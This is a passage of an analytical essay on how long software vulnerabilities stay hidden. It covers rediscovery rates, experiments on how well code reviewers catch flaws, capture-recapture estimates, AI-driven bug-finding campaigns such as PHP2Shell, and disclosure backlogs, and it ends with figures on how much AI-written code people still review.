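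Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a higher estimate the same year in *Taking Stock*. They looked for duplicate discoveries among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers, Android and OpenSSL, and concluded that a second person independently finds 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year.

If others find 100 flaws a year in a program, a rate of 5.7% would imply a stock of about 1,750 flaws, and 17.5% about 570. The rate also matters for Rescorla's question, because someone else has a 25% chance of finding a given flaw within five years at 5.7% a year, compared with 62% at 17.5%. Both figures are below the two-thirds needed in the earlier example, and both include the chance that the finder is honest.

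Both estimates have biases. RAND could see a second discovery only if the finder made it public, so it missed anyone who kept the flaw secret, and the true rate was probably higher than its estimate. A group that collects attacks also has reason to prefer flaws it expects to last. The other study concentrated on popular software, where many hunters compete for rewards and use similar tools. They are likely to find the same flaws more often than if they searched at random, which makes the supply look smaller than it is.

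Mixed difficulty has the same effect. Suppose two teams separately spend a year searching the program with 800 easy and 200 hard flaws. Each finds 404, and they have about 200 in common, nearly all easy. The biologists' formula multiplies the two totals and divides by the overlap, which gives 404 × 404 / 200, or about 816 flaws. The true number is 1,000, so the estimate is about 184 too low, which is close to the number of hard flaws.

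Frequent rediscovery is weak evidence that a program is running out of flaws. Two groups found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL at almost the same time, yet by the end of 2016 people had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL.

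## How well people find flaws when they review code

Nobody knows how many flaws OpenSSL still contains, so we cannot tell from its history what share of its flaws reviewers catch, which researchers call recall. Measuring recall requires code whose flaws are already known. The simplest method is to plant flaws in code and ask developers to review it.

### Two flaws with the same cause

For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues recruited 146 people online, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each person reviewed about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. The researchers did not mention security at this stage.

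Eighty of the reviewers reviewed code that pasted an employee number straight into a database command, which allows SQL injection. The other 66 reviewed code that accepted a quantity without checking its limits, so a user could gain by entering a negative number. For example, a request for minus five days of holiday might add five days to the balance. Both mistakes come from trusting outside input, as Heartbleed did.

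Fifty-two of 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection, and 14 of 66 (21%) found the missing quantity check. The researchers explain that SQL injection is a familiar attack that appears in textbooks and even in a popular web comic, whereas reviewers had to think of an attack themselves to spot the missing check.

The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the absent quantity check did. In all, 60 people never found the flaw in their code. The code also contained an ordinary bug, which about half the reviewers found, and some of those who did not notice the missing quantity check mistook this bug for the vulnerability.

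### Asking people to look for security flaws

A year later, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, tested whether the instructions given to reviewers matter. Their 150 participants reviewed 160 lines of Java that registered users on a website. When the database reported an error, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, a method too weak for the purpose.

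Some participants received no instructions about security. The rest learned that the researchers were interested in security problems, and some also received a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or one with seven items written for this code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
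| The same, with the general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with the tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

In the study by Braz and colleagues, reviewers found 12% of the flaws without the instruction and 54% with it, a large gain from a sentence or two. The paper reports that instructed reviewers were eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of finding a flaw divided by the chance of missing it). Instructed reviewers found about four and a half times as many flaws. The checklists added no benefit that the researchers could distinguish from chance, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest one.

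The one uninstructed reviewer who noticed the password in the log worked at a bank that emails its staff warnings about exactly this mistake. The others most often said they missed it because they were concentrating on something else, such as the structure of the code. Developers may not realise how rarely they think about security. According to *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), most developers do not report focusing on security until asked about it.

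Attention doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the relevant knowledge. One participant read a checklist, considered MD5 and decided that it was a good choice. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws before looking at the checklist. Years of professional experience made no significant difference in either experiment, so the relevant knowledge seems to be fairly specific.

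In an earlier experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a complete but small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three kinds. Nobody found all seven. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. A project that adds reviewers must therefore also spend time checking false alarms.

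### What reviewers catch in real projects

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied reviews in Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system for laptops. They searched about 405,000 reviews for comments with security-related words, read the promising ones, and kept 516 in which a reviewer had caught a security defect. They then traced known security bugs back to 374 changes that reviewers had approved.

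Because the researchers collected the two groups separately, 516 out of 890 is not a recall rate. Flaws that reviewers missed and nobody has found since are in neither group. The comparison still suggests which kinds of flaw reviewers tend to miss.

| Kind of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
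| Poor coordination between parallel tasks | 109 | 13 |
| Access outside a block of memory | 42 | 16 |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 |
| Unchecked input | 9 | 72 |
| Use of a resource after its release or expiry | 3 | 62 |

A reviewer can recognise most of the flaws in the upper rows from a few lines of code. To recognise those in the last three rows, the reviewer usually has to know about another part of the program, such as who can supply the input or when another function releases the memory. Log4Shell was a flaw of this second kind.

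The contrast is probably less sharp than it looks in the table. A reviewer can object to a dangerous function without showing that anyone could exploit it, whereas a missed flaw entered the data only if somebody later reported it as a security bug. The ranking may also differ in other projects, since reviewers of the Chromium browser tended to miss buffer overflows, according to an earlier analysis of 185 of its security issues.

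Reviewers did worse when a change spanned many directories. They did better when they had often reviewed the same file before, but people who had done more reviews overall caught fewer flaws. Paul and colleagues suggest fatigue or haste as the cause, and both would get worse if AI systems gave the same people more code to review. The number of reviewers had no detectable effect. This is only weak evidence against the simplest form of Linus's law, because a project may assign more people to its most difficult changes, which would hide any benefit of extra reviewers.

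### Linus's law and too many cooks

Meneely and Williams (2009) contrasted Linus's law with the proverb that too many cooks spoil the broth. Using the commit history of the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, they measured how developers' work on each file overlapped and compared the results with the file's known vulnerabilities. Meneely and Williams (2010) repeated the analysis on PHP and Wireshark and added 18 months of newly discovered Linux vulnerabilities. In his dissertation on the same three projects, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, Meneely reports that files changed by six or more developers were more likely to have at least one vulnerability discovered after release.

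This result is weak evidence against Linus's law. The study counted people who changed a file, but Raymond's claim was about people who use, test and debug the program. Files that many people change also tend to be larger and edited more often, which creates more opportunities for mistakes. And if having more people examine code does uncover more flaws, the most closely examined files would have more known vulnerabilities.

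Comparisons between whole projects are more favorable to code review. *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* (Thompson, 2017) found that adopting code review may reduce security problems in projects already prone to them.

### What an extra reviewer adds

If one reviewer finds a share r of the flaws, and n reviewers search independently, the share that all of them miss is

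(1 − r)^n

Two reviewers who each find half the flaws would together miss a quarter. With the recall measured in the two experiments by Braz and colleagues, the formula gives these results:

| Flaw and instructions | Found by one reviewer | Missed by two | Missed by five | Reviewers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password in the log, no instructions | 3% | 94% | 86% | 98 |
| Missing quantity check, no instructions | 21% | 62% | 30% | 13 |
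| Password in the log, told to look for security | 46% | 29% | 4% | 5 |
| MD5, told to look for security | 61% | 15% | 1% | 4 |
| SQL injection, no instructions | 65% | 12% | 0.5% | 3 |

Few projects can find five reviewers for each change, let alone 13. Telling two reviewers to look for security flaws would be more likely to catch the password in the log than asking five to review the code as usual.

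Real reviewers will fall short of these figures, partly because some flaws are hard for everybody to find. Suppose half of a project's flaws are SQL injections and half are missing quantity checks, so the average recall is 43%. Using that average in the formula suggests that five reviewers would miss 6% of the flaws. But they would miss almost none of the SQL injections and 30% of the missing quantity checks, or 15% of all the flaws.

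Reviewers on the same project also share habits. The formula would work for strangers drawn at random, but colleagues learn from each other and follow the same customs. Everyone at the bank with the warning emails might notice a password in a log, while a team elsewhere might all miss it. If 21% of teams knew to look for a missing quantity check and no one in the other teams did, five reviewers from one team would miss it 79% of the time, no better than one. (Whether AI reviewers share blind spots in the same way is a separate question.)

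Having the same person reread the code also helps less than the formula suggests. In the 2021 experiment, 21% of participants found the missing check on the first reading. Only 13% of the rest found it on the second, even though by then they knew there was something to find.

People may also read less carefully when they expect someone else to check. Three of the uninstructed reviewers in the 2022 experiment said finding the weak password method was not their responsibility, and one assumed there would be a separate security assessment. A second reviewer who sees that a colleague has approved a change could easily think the same way.

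### How far the experiments can be trusted

Some differences between the experiments and ordinary review raise the results, and others lower them. The participants did not know the code, and the volunteers in the two online experiments had little at stake beyond a $5 donation to charity for each completed review. Maintainers know their own code and have to deal with any flaws they miss, so their recall could be higher. In Chromium OS, reviewers who knew a file caught more flaws.

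Other features make the task easier than real work. Each change was short and self-contained, with at least one flaw that a reviewer could find without opening another file, whereas a maintainer may read dozens of harmless changes for each dangerous one. The people who finished the experiments may also have been unusually motivated, since 357 of the 522 who opened the link in 2022 did not finish. None of the planted flaws resembled the arithmetic behind the OpenBSD flaw or the combination of features behind Log4Shell.

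The 21% and 46% figures are therefore uncertain estimates of how often maintainers find flaws. The comparisons within each experiment are more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned people to the different flaws and instructions.

### Whether poor recall explains the long lifetimes

Reviewers normally read a change once, before it enters the project. Their recall determines how many flaws get in but has little effect on how long those flaws last. If recall at review rose from 20% to 60%, half as many flaws would enter, but each would still remain until somebody came across it.

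How long a hidden flaw lasts depends on how often people read the accepted code and how much they notice. The formula fitted to the lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured gives a hidden flaw about a 22% chance of discovery each year. By coincidence, nearly the same share of uninstructed reviewers, 21%, found the missing quantity check. One ordinary reading of all the code each year would therefore be enough to produce the measured lifetimes, even if fuzzers and users found nothing. At either rate, about 30% of flaws would last more than five years. If the annual reader was looking for security flaws and found 46% of them, only about 4% would last that long.

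These calculations assume that each reading is independent, so they overestimate how much rereading helps. Still, they suggest that low recall could account for the lifetimes only if people reread the code about once a year, and there is little sign that they do. One of the iSCSI flaws in Linux lasted about 15 years, although it was a careless use of sprintf, a kind of mistake that Chromium OS reviewers caught in all 53 recorded cases. Heartbleed went unreported for two years, and then two groups found it within two weeks of each other. The first disclosures in Bash and Log4j led researchers to several more flaws within weeks. Discoveries would not come in bursts like these if the main obstacle were that the flaws are hard to see.

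Internet News' *Linus' Law is Alive and Well for Software Security* (2015) quotes Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, as saying that serious flaws had survived in open-source code because "the eyeballs weren't really looking." The foundation raises money to pay for code review, and Zemlin was speaking from general knowledge, but the bursts support his claim.

Neglect is a weaker explanation for flaws that depend on several parts of a program. OpenBSD's developers are known for reading their code carefully, but the flaw in its handling of selective acknowledgements lasted 27 years. More review by similar readers might not have helped much. The bursts are also a biased sample, because searches that find nothing rarely make the news.

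Projects record who approved a change but not who read the file afterwards, so nobody can measure rereading directly. As the nearest substitute, Iannone and colleagues found that the median vulnerability survived nine changes to the affected files. Even if people editing those files had made every discovery, the chance of discovery per change would be only about 7%. Those developers had opened the files for some other purpose, much like the uninstructed reviewers, 32 of 33 of whom missed the password in the log.

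## AI searches of old code

If old flaws last because nobody rereads the code, an easy way to reread it should uncover many of them quickly. Several companies have tried this with AI systems since late 2025. Each campaign finds a sample of the hidden flaws, which can help to show how many there are and how old they are, but only if the search doesn't favour some flaws over others. All of these campaigns have such a bias.

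### What each campaign found

In January 2026, OpenSSL's maintainers announced twelve vulnerabilities at once. AISLE, a company that builds AI tools for finding flaws, had found all twelve. This does not show what share of all OpenSSL's flaws the company found. Anthropic (2026) lists another OpenSSL flaw, rated critical, that its own models found, so AISLE had not found them all.

The search in which Claude Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $20,000. Anthropic ran the model on the code about a thousand times and got several dozen other findings as well. If "several dozen" means about 40, the search cost roughly $500 per finding. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but PC Gamer's *Anthropic's new Claude Mythos AI model has apparently found thousands of vulnerabilities* quotes the company's warning that this price "only makes sense with full hindsight".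 Anthropic had to pay for all the runs because it could not know in advance which one would find the flaw.

Microsoft's MDASH system divides the work among more than 100 AI agents running on several models. The agents look for flaws, debate whether each one is real and try to prove that an attacker could exploit it, according to Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). One researcher and one intern spent three months using it on parts of the Linux kernel. They sent the kernel's developers 59 bug reports, which led to 33 CVEs. The bugs were over eight years old on average, and three were more than 20, according to ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw*.

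Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to* describes how Forescout, a security company, searched ten TCP/IP stacks, the components that let devices such as medical equipment and building controllers communicate over a network. Ordinary code scanners first flagged suspicious patterns, using 32 rules the researchers had developed with the help of records from earlier investigations. AI agents built around Anthropic's Claude models then examined whether an attacker could reach the suspect code. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the flaw, with people helping where necessary. It produced 312 distinct suspected flaws. Testing and review confirmed 99 as vulnerabilities, 66 of them new.

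The models cost between $1,200 and $2,300, or about $12 to $23 for each confirmed vulnerability. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and the validation about 80. Forescout compares these 90 hours with roughly nine months of manual code analysis in Project Memoria, its investigation of similar software in 2020 and 2021. The comparison overstates the time saved, because the 90 hours exclude building the system, and the scanning rules include some lessons from the earlier work.

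By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used its model Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had found 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company's update on its effort to secure important software. By 2 November, the total from all its Claude models had reached 37,966.

### How many of the findings are real

Six outside security firms check some of Anthropic's findings. By November they had reviewed 6,376 and judged 6,009 (94.2%) valid. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), "valid" includes even flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because an attacker couldn't normally reach the code.

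The firms have also reviewed only a sixth of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes those that look most serious, so their 94% figure may not hold for the 31,590 they haven't reviewed. Forescout counted every suspected vulnerability its system raised, and only about a third were real.

The models also overrate severity. As of May, reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 valid but agreed with the severity rating for 1,094, so about three in ten of the real flaws were less serious than the model had estimated.

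About two-thirds of the CVE records that Anthropic has published so far concern memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside a block of memory or uses memory after releasing it. Forescout's system was also best at finding memory errors and worse at finding mistakes of logic or design, such as predictable values that should have been random. One likely reason is that crashing the program is often enough to prove a memory error. That test doesn't work for a flaw like Log4Shell, where the feature behaves as its author intended.

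This bias is partly useful because some memory errors are hard for people to see. In the Chromium OS reviews, human reviewers caught only 3 of the 65 recorded uses of a resource after its release or expiry. Anthropic's published list has about 15 errors in which a program uses memory after releasing it, in projects including the Linux kernel, FreeBSD and OpenSSL.

### The age of PHP2Shell

On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, fixed two vulnerabilities that let a stranger run code on a web server. The pair became famous as PHP2Shell, and news reports differed widely on its age. Infobae (2026) wrote that the problem had gone unsolved for 22 years. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, wrote that the flaws had existed "for decades". ITPro gave an age of almost 15 years, and Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug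 puts websites at risk* (2026) gave more than ten.

The 22 years are counted from July 2004, when the researcher Stefan Esser published a warning about an earlier flaw with a related cause, in what PHP did when it reached its memory limit. A user, zor (2004), passed the warning on to PHP's public bug tracker in *PHP memory_limit remote vulnerability(includes 5.0.0)*, and PHP's developers marked the entry as closed.

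Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that independent analysis traces the earliest vulnerable code behind the 2026 flaws to PHP 5.4.0, released in March 2012. That gives a lifetime of a little under 15 years, which is the figure to compare with those in the code histories. It could still rise, because PHP's developers haven't stated the full range of affected versions.

In 2024, a developer under contract to the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, noticed signs of the problem behind one of the two PHP2Shell flaws, according to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない* (2026). The maintainers had overlooked the problem for about 12 years. They left it unrepaired for two more because nobody knew of a way to attack it, other problems looked more urgent, and the proposed repairs risked breaking existing programs.

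Researchers at Calif, a security company, began examining PHP with an AI model on 30 July 2026 and had a method of attack by 1 August, which they reported on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and the security company Wiz added further methods of attack on 24 August.

Calif published a separate old PHP flaw in May. *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026) describes a mistake in the function that rebuilds stored data, in code that had been vulnerable since PHP 5.1.

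Two more old flaws became public in the same autumn as PHP2Shell. One, nginx2root, is in NGINX, a very common web server, and dates from a 2015 release. Xint, an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, identified it first, and several research teams, including those at Wiz and Rapid7, found it separately. The other was 18 years old and in EDK II, open-source code for the firmware that starts a computer before its operating system loads.

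### Why the finds are so old

Flaws aged 15, 18, 21 and 27 years are weak evidence against a mean lifetime of about four years, because they are the ones that made headlines, and a large enough batch of flaws will nearly always contain an old one.

Suppose a search draws 59 flaws, the number in Microsoft's Linux batch, at random from a population that follows the exponential formula with a mean of 4.1 years. The expected age of the oldest is the mean multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/59 (about 4.7), or roughly 19 years. The true answer would be somewhat lower because the formula overstates the number of flaws older than about 14 years. A headline about a flaw nearly 20 years old is therefore consistent with an ordinary batch. A campaign with thousands of findings would probably include some nearly as old as the code itself.

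A batch's average age is more informative than the age of its oldest bug, and the Linux bugs in Microsoft's batch averaged more than eight years old. Alexopoulos and colleagues found a mean lifetime of 4.7 years for Linux vulnerabilities, and Qu found 2.1 years for all kernel bugs. Lifetimes in the Alexopoulos data were rising by about 43 days per calendar year, but another decade at that rate would add little more than a year, too little to explain the gap.

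Part of the gap could arise because the two averages cover different flaws. The code histories average the ages of flaws when people fixed them, while a search finds flaws that are still hidden. If new flaws arrive steadily and each hidden one has the same chance of discovery every year, the two averages are equal. If some flaws are harder to find than others, the hard ones accumulate and raise the average age of those still hidden.

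Suppose programmers add 1,000 flaws a year, of which 800 are easy and last one year on average, while 200 are hard and last ten. The average lifetime is 2.8 years. Once the numbers settle, the code contains about 800 hidden easy flaws and 2,000 hidden hard ones, and the average age of everything hidden is

(800 × 1 + 2,000 × 10) / 2,800 = 7.4 years

A search that picked from this stock at random would find flaws far older than the average lifetime, even if it did not target old code.

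So the Linux result could reflect the mixture of easy and hard flaws that Alexopoulos and colleagues didn't see in their data. But Microsoft's team covered only some of the kernel's subsystems, so it may just have scanned older parts. A single average isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

In other cases, researchers clearly picked targets likely to contain old flaws. Forescout chose software for devices that stay in service for many years. Calif's work on PHP followed up a kind of bug known since 2004, and Esser had joined the company that spring. A search of code unchanged since 2005 can only find flaws at least that old. When researchers use AI systems to search recent code, they find recent flaws. Searchlight Cyber used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find one in WordPress, the website software. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026) dates that vulnerability to versions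 released since December 2025, and Searchlight Cyber published it in July 2026, when it was about seven months old.

### Estimating what is left

The number of vulnerabilities left in old code depends on how many the searches missed. One way to measure a system's recall is to test it on known flaws. MDASH found all 21 vulnerabilities that Microsoft had planted in a private sample driver, with no false alarms. It also found 96% of the flaws that Microsoft had confirmed over five years in one Windows component and 100% of those in another.

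SecurityBrief Asia reports that those percentages rest on 28 past flaws in the first component and seven in the second. A system with a true recall of only 65% would find all seven flaws in the second component about one time in twenty. The planted flaws come from an exercise that Microsoft uses in job interviews, so a good candidate must be able to find them in reasonable time. The past flaws had already been found, and public descriptions of them may have been in the models' training data.

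Forescout's test was harder, or its system was weaker. It found 33 of 82 vulnerabilities that people already knew about, a recall of 40%. This result allows a rough estimate of the whole stock by capture-recapture, the biologists' method of marking fish. Here the 82 known flaws are the marked fish. If the system found 40% of those, and it found flaws at random, it also found about 40% of all the flaws in the ten stacks. It confirmed 99, so the total would be

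99 × 82 / 33 = 246

People had found 82 of an estimated 246 flaws and the AI system found another 66, for a total of 148, which would leave about 98 still hidden. Of the 99 flaws the AI system found, 33 were already known, so people had found about a third of all the flaws before it searched.

Chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 190 to 290. A bigger problem is that the researchers based some of the scanning rules on earlier findings, so the system was probably better at finding the known flaws than at finding similar ones nobody had seen. If, for example, it found 40% of the known flaws but only 20% of the unknown ones, the 66 new finds would imply 330 unknown flaws, and the total would be 412, not 246.

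The sets of stacks also differ. Project Memoria covered 14, and the new study covered ten, of which only seven had been studied before. In the other three the system could find new flaws but had few or no known ones to find again, which makes the overlap look too small and the estimate too high. If, for example, 24 of the 99 flaws were in those three stacks and all 82 known ones were in the other seven, the estimate for the seven would be

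75 × 82 / 33 = 186

and there would be no estimate at all for the other three.

Flaws that are hard for both people and machines to find also bias the estimate. Neither catch will contain them, so the estimate will be too low by roughly their number, as in the example of the two teams searching the same program. Forescout's system did poorly on logic and design errors, and any that people had also overlooked are missing from the 246.

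Some of these errors raise the estimate and others lower it, and nobody has the figures to say which is largest. The true total is at least 148, the number of distinct flaws already known. The 66 new flaws are a firmer finding than the estimate. People had spent months on most of this software, yet a search that cost about $2,000 in model fees raised the number of known flaws by 80%.

Mozilla's work on Firefox hints at how much AI searches can miss. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Most of the 271 were presumably already in version 148, since browsers don't acquire hundreds of vulnerabilities in two releases. If so, the earlier search found less than a tenth of the two searches' combined total. Anthropic, which reported the comparison,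 doesn't say how much effort went into each search, so some of the difference could be due to Mozilla looking harder the second time. Even so, the comparison suggests that code may still have many vulnerabilities after one AI search.

### Unattended or invisible

Sceptics think these campaigns show how little people had searched for such bugs, not that AI systems can find bugs people can't. PHP2Shell fits this view well. Daniel Card, a security consultant, said in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that Calif's researchers used an AI model to help, "but a human decided where to look", building on the 2004 bug. Maintainers had seen signs of the problem in 2024. According to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world's websites*, Thai Duong, Calif's chief executive, said people had flagged this class of bug decades earlier and dismissed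 it as too hard to exploit.

A shortage of staff may also help explain why flaws in PHP went unfound. The foundation has one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026). Forescout's success also depended heavily on people, since its scanners started from patterns that human researchers already knew to be suspicious. The low cost of the searches suggests that finding many of the flaws only required someone to read the code.

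People had noticed the weakness behind PHP2Shell and decided that it wasn't dangerous, so it was not simply neglected. To exploit it, an attacker had to make a server run out of memory at exactly the right moment, which took long and repetitive trial and error. Sagi Tzadik, a researcher at Wiz, said that nobody had fixed the bug because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one" (WIRED, cited in The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*). The maintainers' judgement may have been reasonable in 2024, but it depended on attackers being unwilling to do that much trial and error, and now anybody can have a machine do it. Other flaws in old bug trackers may also be labelled "impractical", and a model could go through those lists more easily than it could search the code from scratch.

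Neglect is an even weaker explanation for flaws in the most closely watched code. OpenBSD's reputation rests on its developers reading their code closely, and its flaw in selective acknowledgements depended on two oversights and a quirk of circular arithmetic. FFmpeg's flaw survived years of heavy fuzzing. Firefox has a paid security team and a long record of outside scrutiny. If finding its flaws had only required someone to read the code, Opus 4.6 should have found most of them, but it seems to have missed the great majority, which a better model later found.

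The evidence therefore supports different explanations for different code. In forgotten network stacks, a cheap, fairly mediocre model finds many bugs, while in Firefox the number found depends on how good the model is. Jake Williams of Hunter Strategy, a security consultancy, told WIRED that more long-lived bugs would surface but that "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit". He is probably right about the bugs that today's models can find, but better models, like better fuzzers, have so far always found bugs that earlier ones missed.

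### From report to repair

Finding a flaw shortens its lifetime only if somebody fixes the code. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) shared Anthropic's first figures with an open-source security mailing list, and the company has updated them since.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
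| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unpatched reports tripled even though the share patched doubled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic added about 21 reports a day to its total, and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the reports they already have, which happens to be close to the mean lifetime that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured for flaws found by earlier methods.

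The calculation is probably too pessimistic. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers normally get 90 days before a finder publishes the details. Some fixes go uncounted because projects don't announce them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an independent check, so some are false alarms that need no patch. The November totals already exclude some duplicate reports. A more cautious reading is that maintainers have replied to 3,635 reports, about seven in ten, and have patched at most about one in six of those.

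Anthropic reported in May that high and critical flaws took two weeks to patch on average, not counting those still unpatched. Companies using a Claude model on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. These companies pay people to maintain their code, whereas most open-source repairs depend on volunteers. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked the company to report flaws more slowly so that they could design the patches.

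Maintainers also receive worthless reports mixed in with genuine ones. PHP's security team published 15 CVEs between July and the autumn of 2026, while also handling more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. In early 2026, the widely used data-transfer tool curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities, after a flood of poor reports, many of them written with AI. The payments had encouraged people to submit anything that looked like a vulnerability. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a programme that supports open-source projects, tries to avoid adding to maintainers' workload by having security engineers check findings first.

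Even well-staffed projects have had to change their plans. The developers of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, postponed a release from 29 October to 19 November 2026 to make time for the fixes, the number of which had risen by 86% compared with the previous version.

The delay leaves some flaws dormant even though several people outside the projects know about them. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings by November, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates or not worth fixing, and Anthropic may have reported others directly. The company says many confirmed flaws are waiting because it and its partners lack the capacity to report them.

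VulnCheck, a security company, expects researchers with AI tools to find many of the same flaws independently, and worries about how many of them attackers will find first. At the older estimated rates of rediscovery, 5.7% a year from RAND and 15% to 20% from Herr, Schneier and Morris, outsiders would find about 240 to 830 flaws from a stockpile of 4,147 in a year. Both estimates predate current AI tools. Calif and OpenAI reported the same weakness in PHP on the same day, and several teams found nginx2root, which suggests that people who run similar models on the same code now tend to find the same flaws.

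That changes the balance of benefits and harms in Rescorla's argument about whether publishing flaws does any good. When many people have similar tools, a criminal is more likely to find the same flaw as a researcher, which favours publishing. But publishing also becomes riskier, because attackers can use AI to turn a patch into an attack before most machines are patched.

Amazon's monitoring system detected an attempted PHP2Shell attack on 17 October, four days before the fix, and it is unclear how the attackers knew about the flaw. Details leaked from 20 October, so the maintainers published a day early, and within hours attackers were making attempts on a huge scale. Few break-ins were confirmed, at least in the first three weeks, partly because a working attack is much harder against a real server than in a demonstration. The first repair was incomplete, as it had been with Bash, and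 two days later PHP's developers announced a related flaw that affected fully patched versions.

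## AI-written code and the flaws found in it so far

AI systems help remove flaws from old code by searching for them, but they also write new code, some of which contains flaws. Their effect on the number of hidden flaws depends on how much code they write, how often it is wrong, whether anyone reads it, and how long the mistakes remain.

### How much code AI systems write

The largest reported shares of AI-written code come from companies with an interest in AI's success. Google reported that AI generated 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026. Google says its developers review this code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. Meta was aiming for a similar share by mid-2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). These figures are self-reported and depend on how a company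 counts lines that an engineer accepts from a model and then edits.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude made 3,957 commits and added nearly 500,000 lines within a few weeks in a compiler project that the company published. Liu and colleagues think people are unlikely to review all AI-written code thoroughly at that speed.

Outsiders can count only the changes that carry a trace of AI, such as a line in the commit message that names an AI tool as co-author. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports on 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By the end of the period it covers, 17% of their pull requests (proposed code changes) had such traces. The AI tool Claude Code accounts for more than 4% of all public commits on GitHub, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security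 Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

The share of AI-authored commits varies widely between projects. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined 205 repositories and found no AI-authored commits in 57% of them, but in one repository they made up 56% of commits. Most counts based on traces are also too low. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, shows that searching for only one kind of trace can find as few as one in 30 commits by an agent, an AI system that edits files and submits changes with little supervision. Google's 75% is therefore higher than the public figures partly because its share really is higher and partly because the public counts miss AI-authored commits.

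### What people still read

In June 2025, a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

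Because more developers were also submitting changes, the company's total volume of changes grew 3.1 times, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The shares understate the change, because the volume grew too. If the shares and the volume cover the same months, every 100 pull requests before the change became 310 after it:

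| What people did with the change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Commented on it | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

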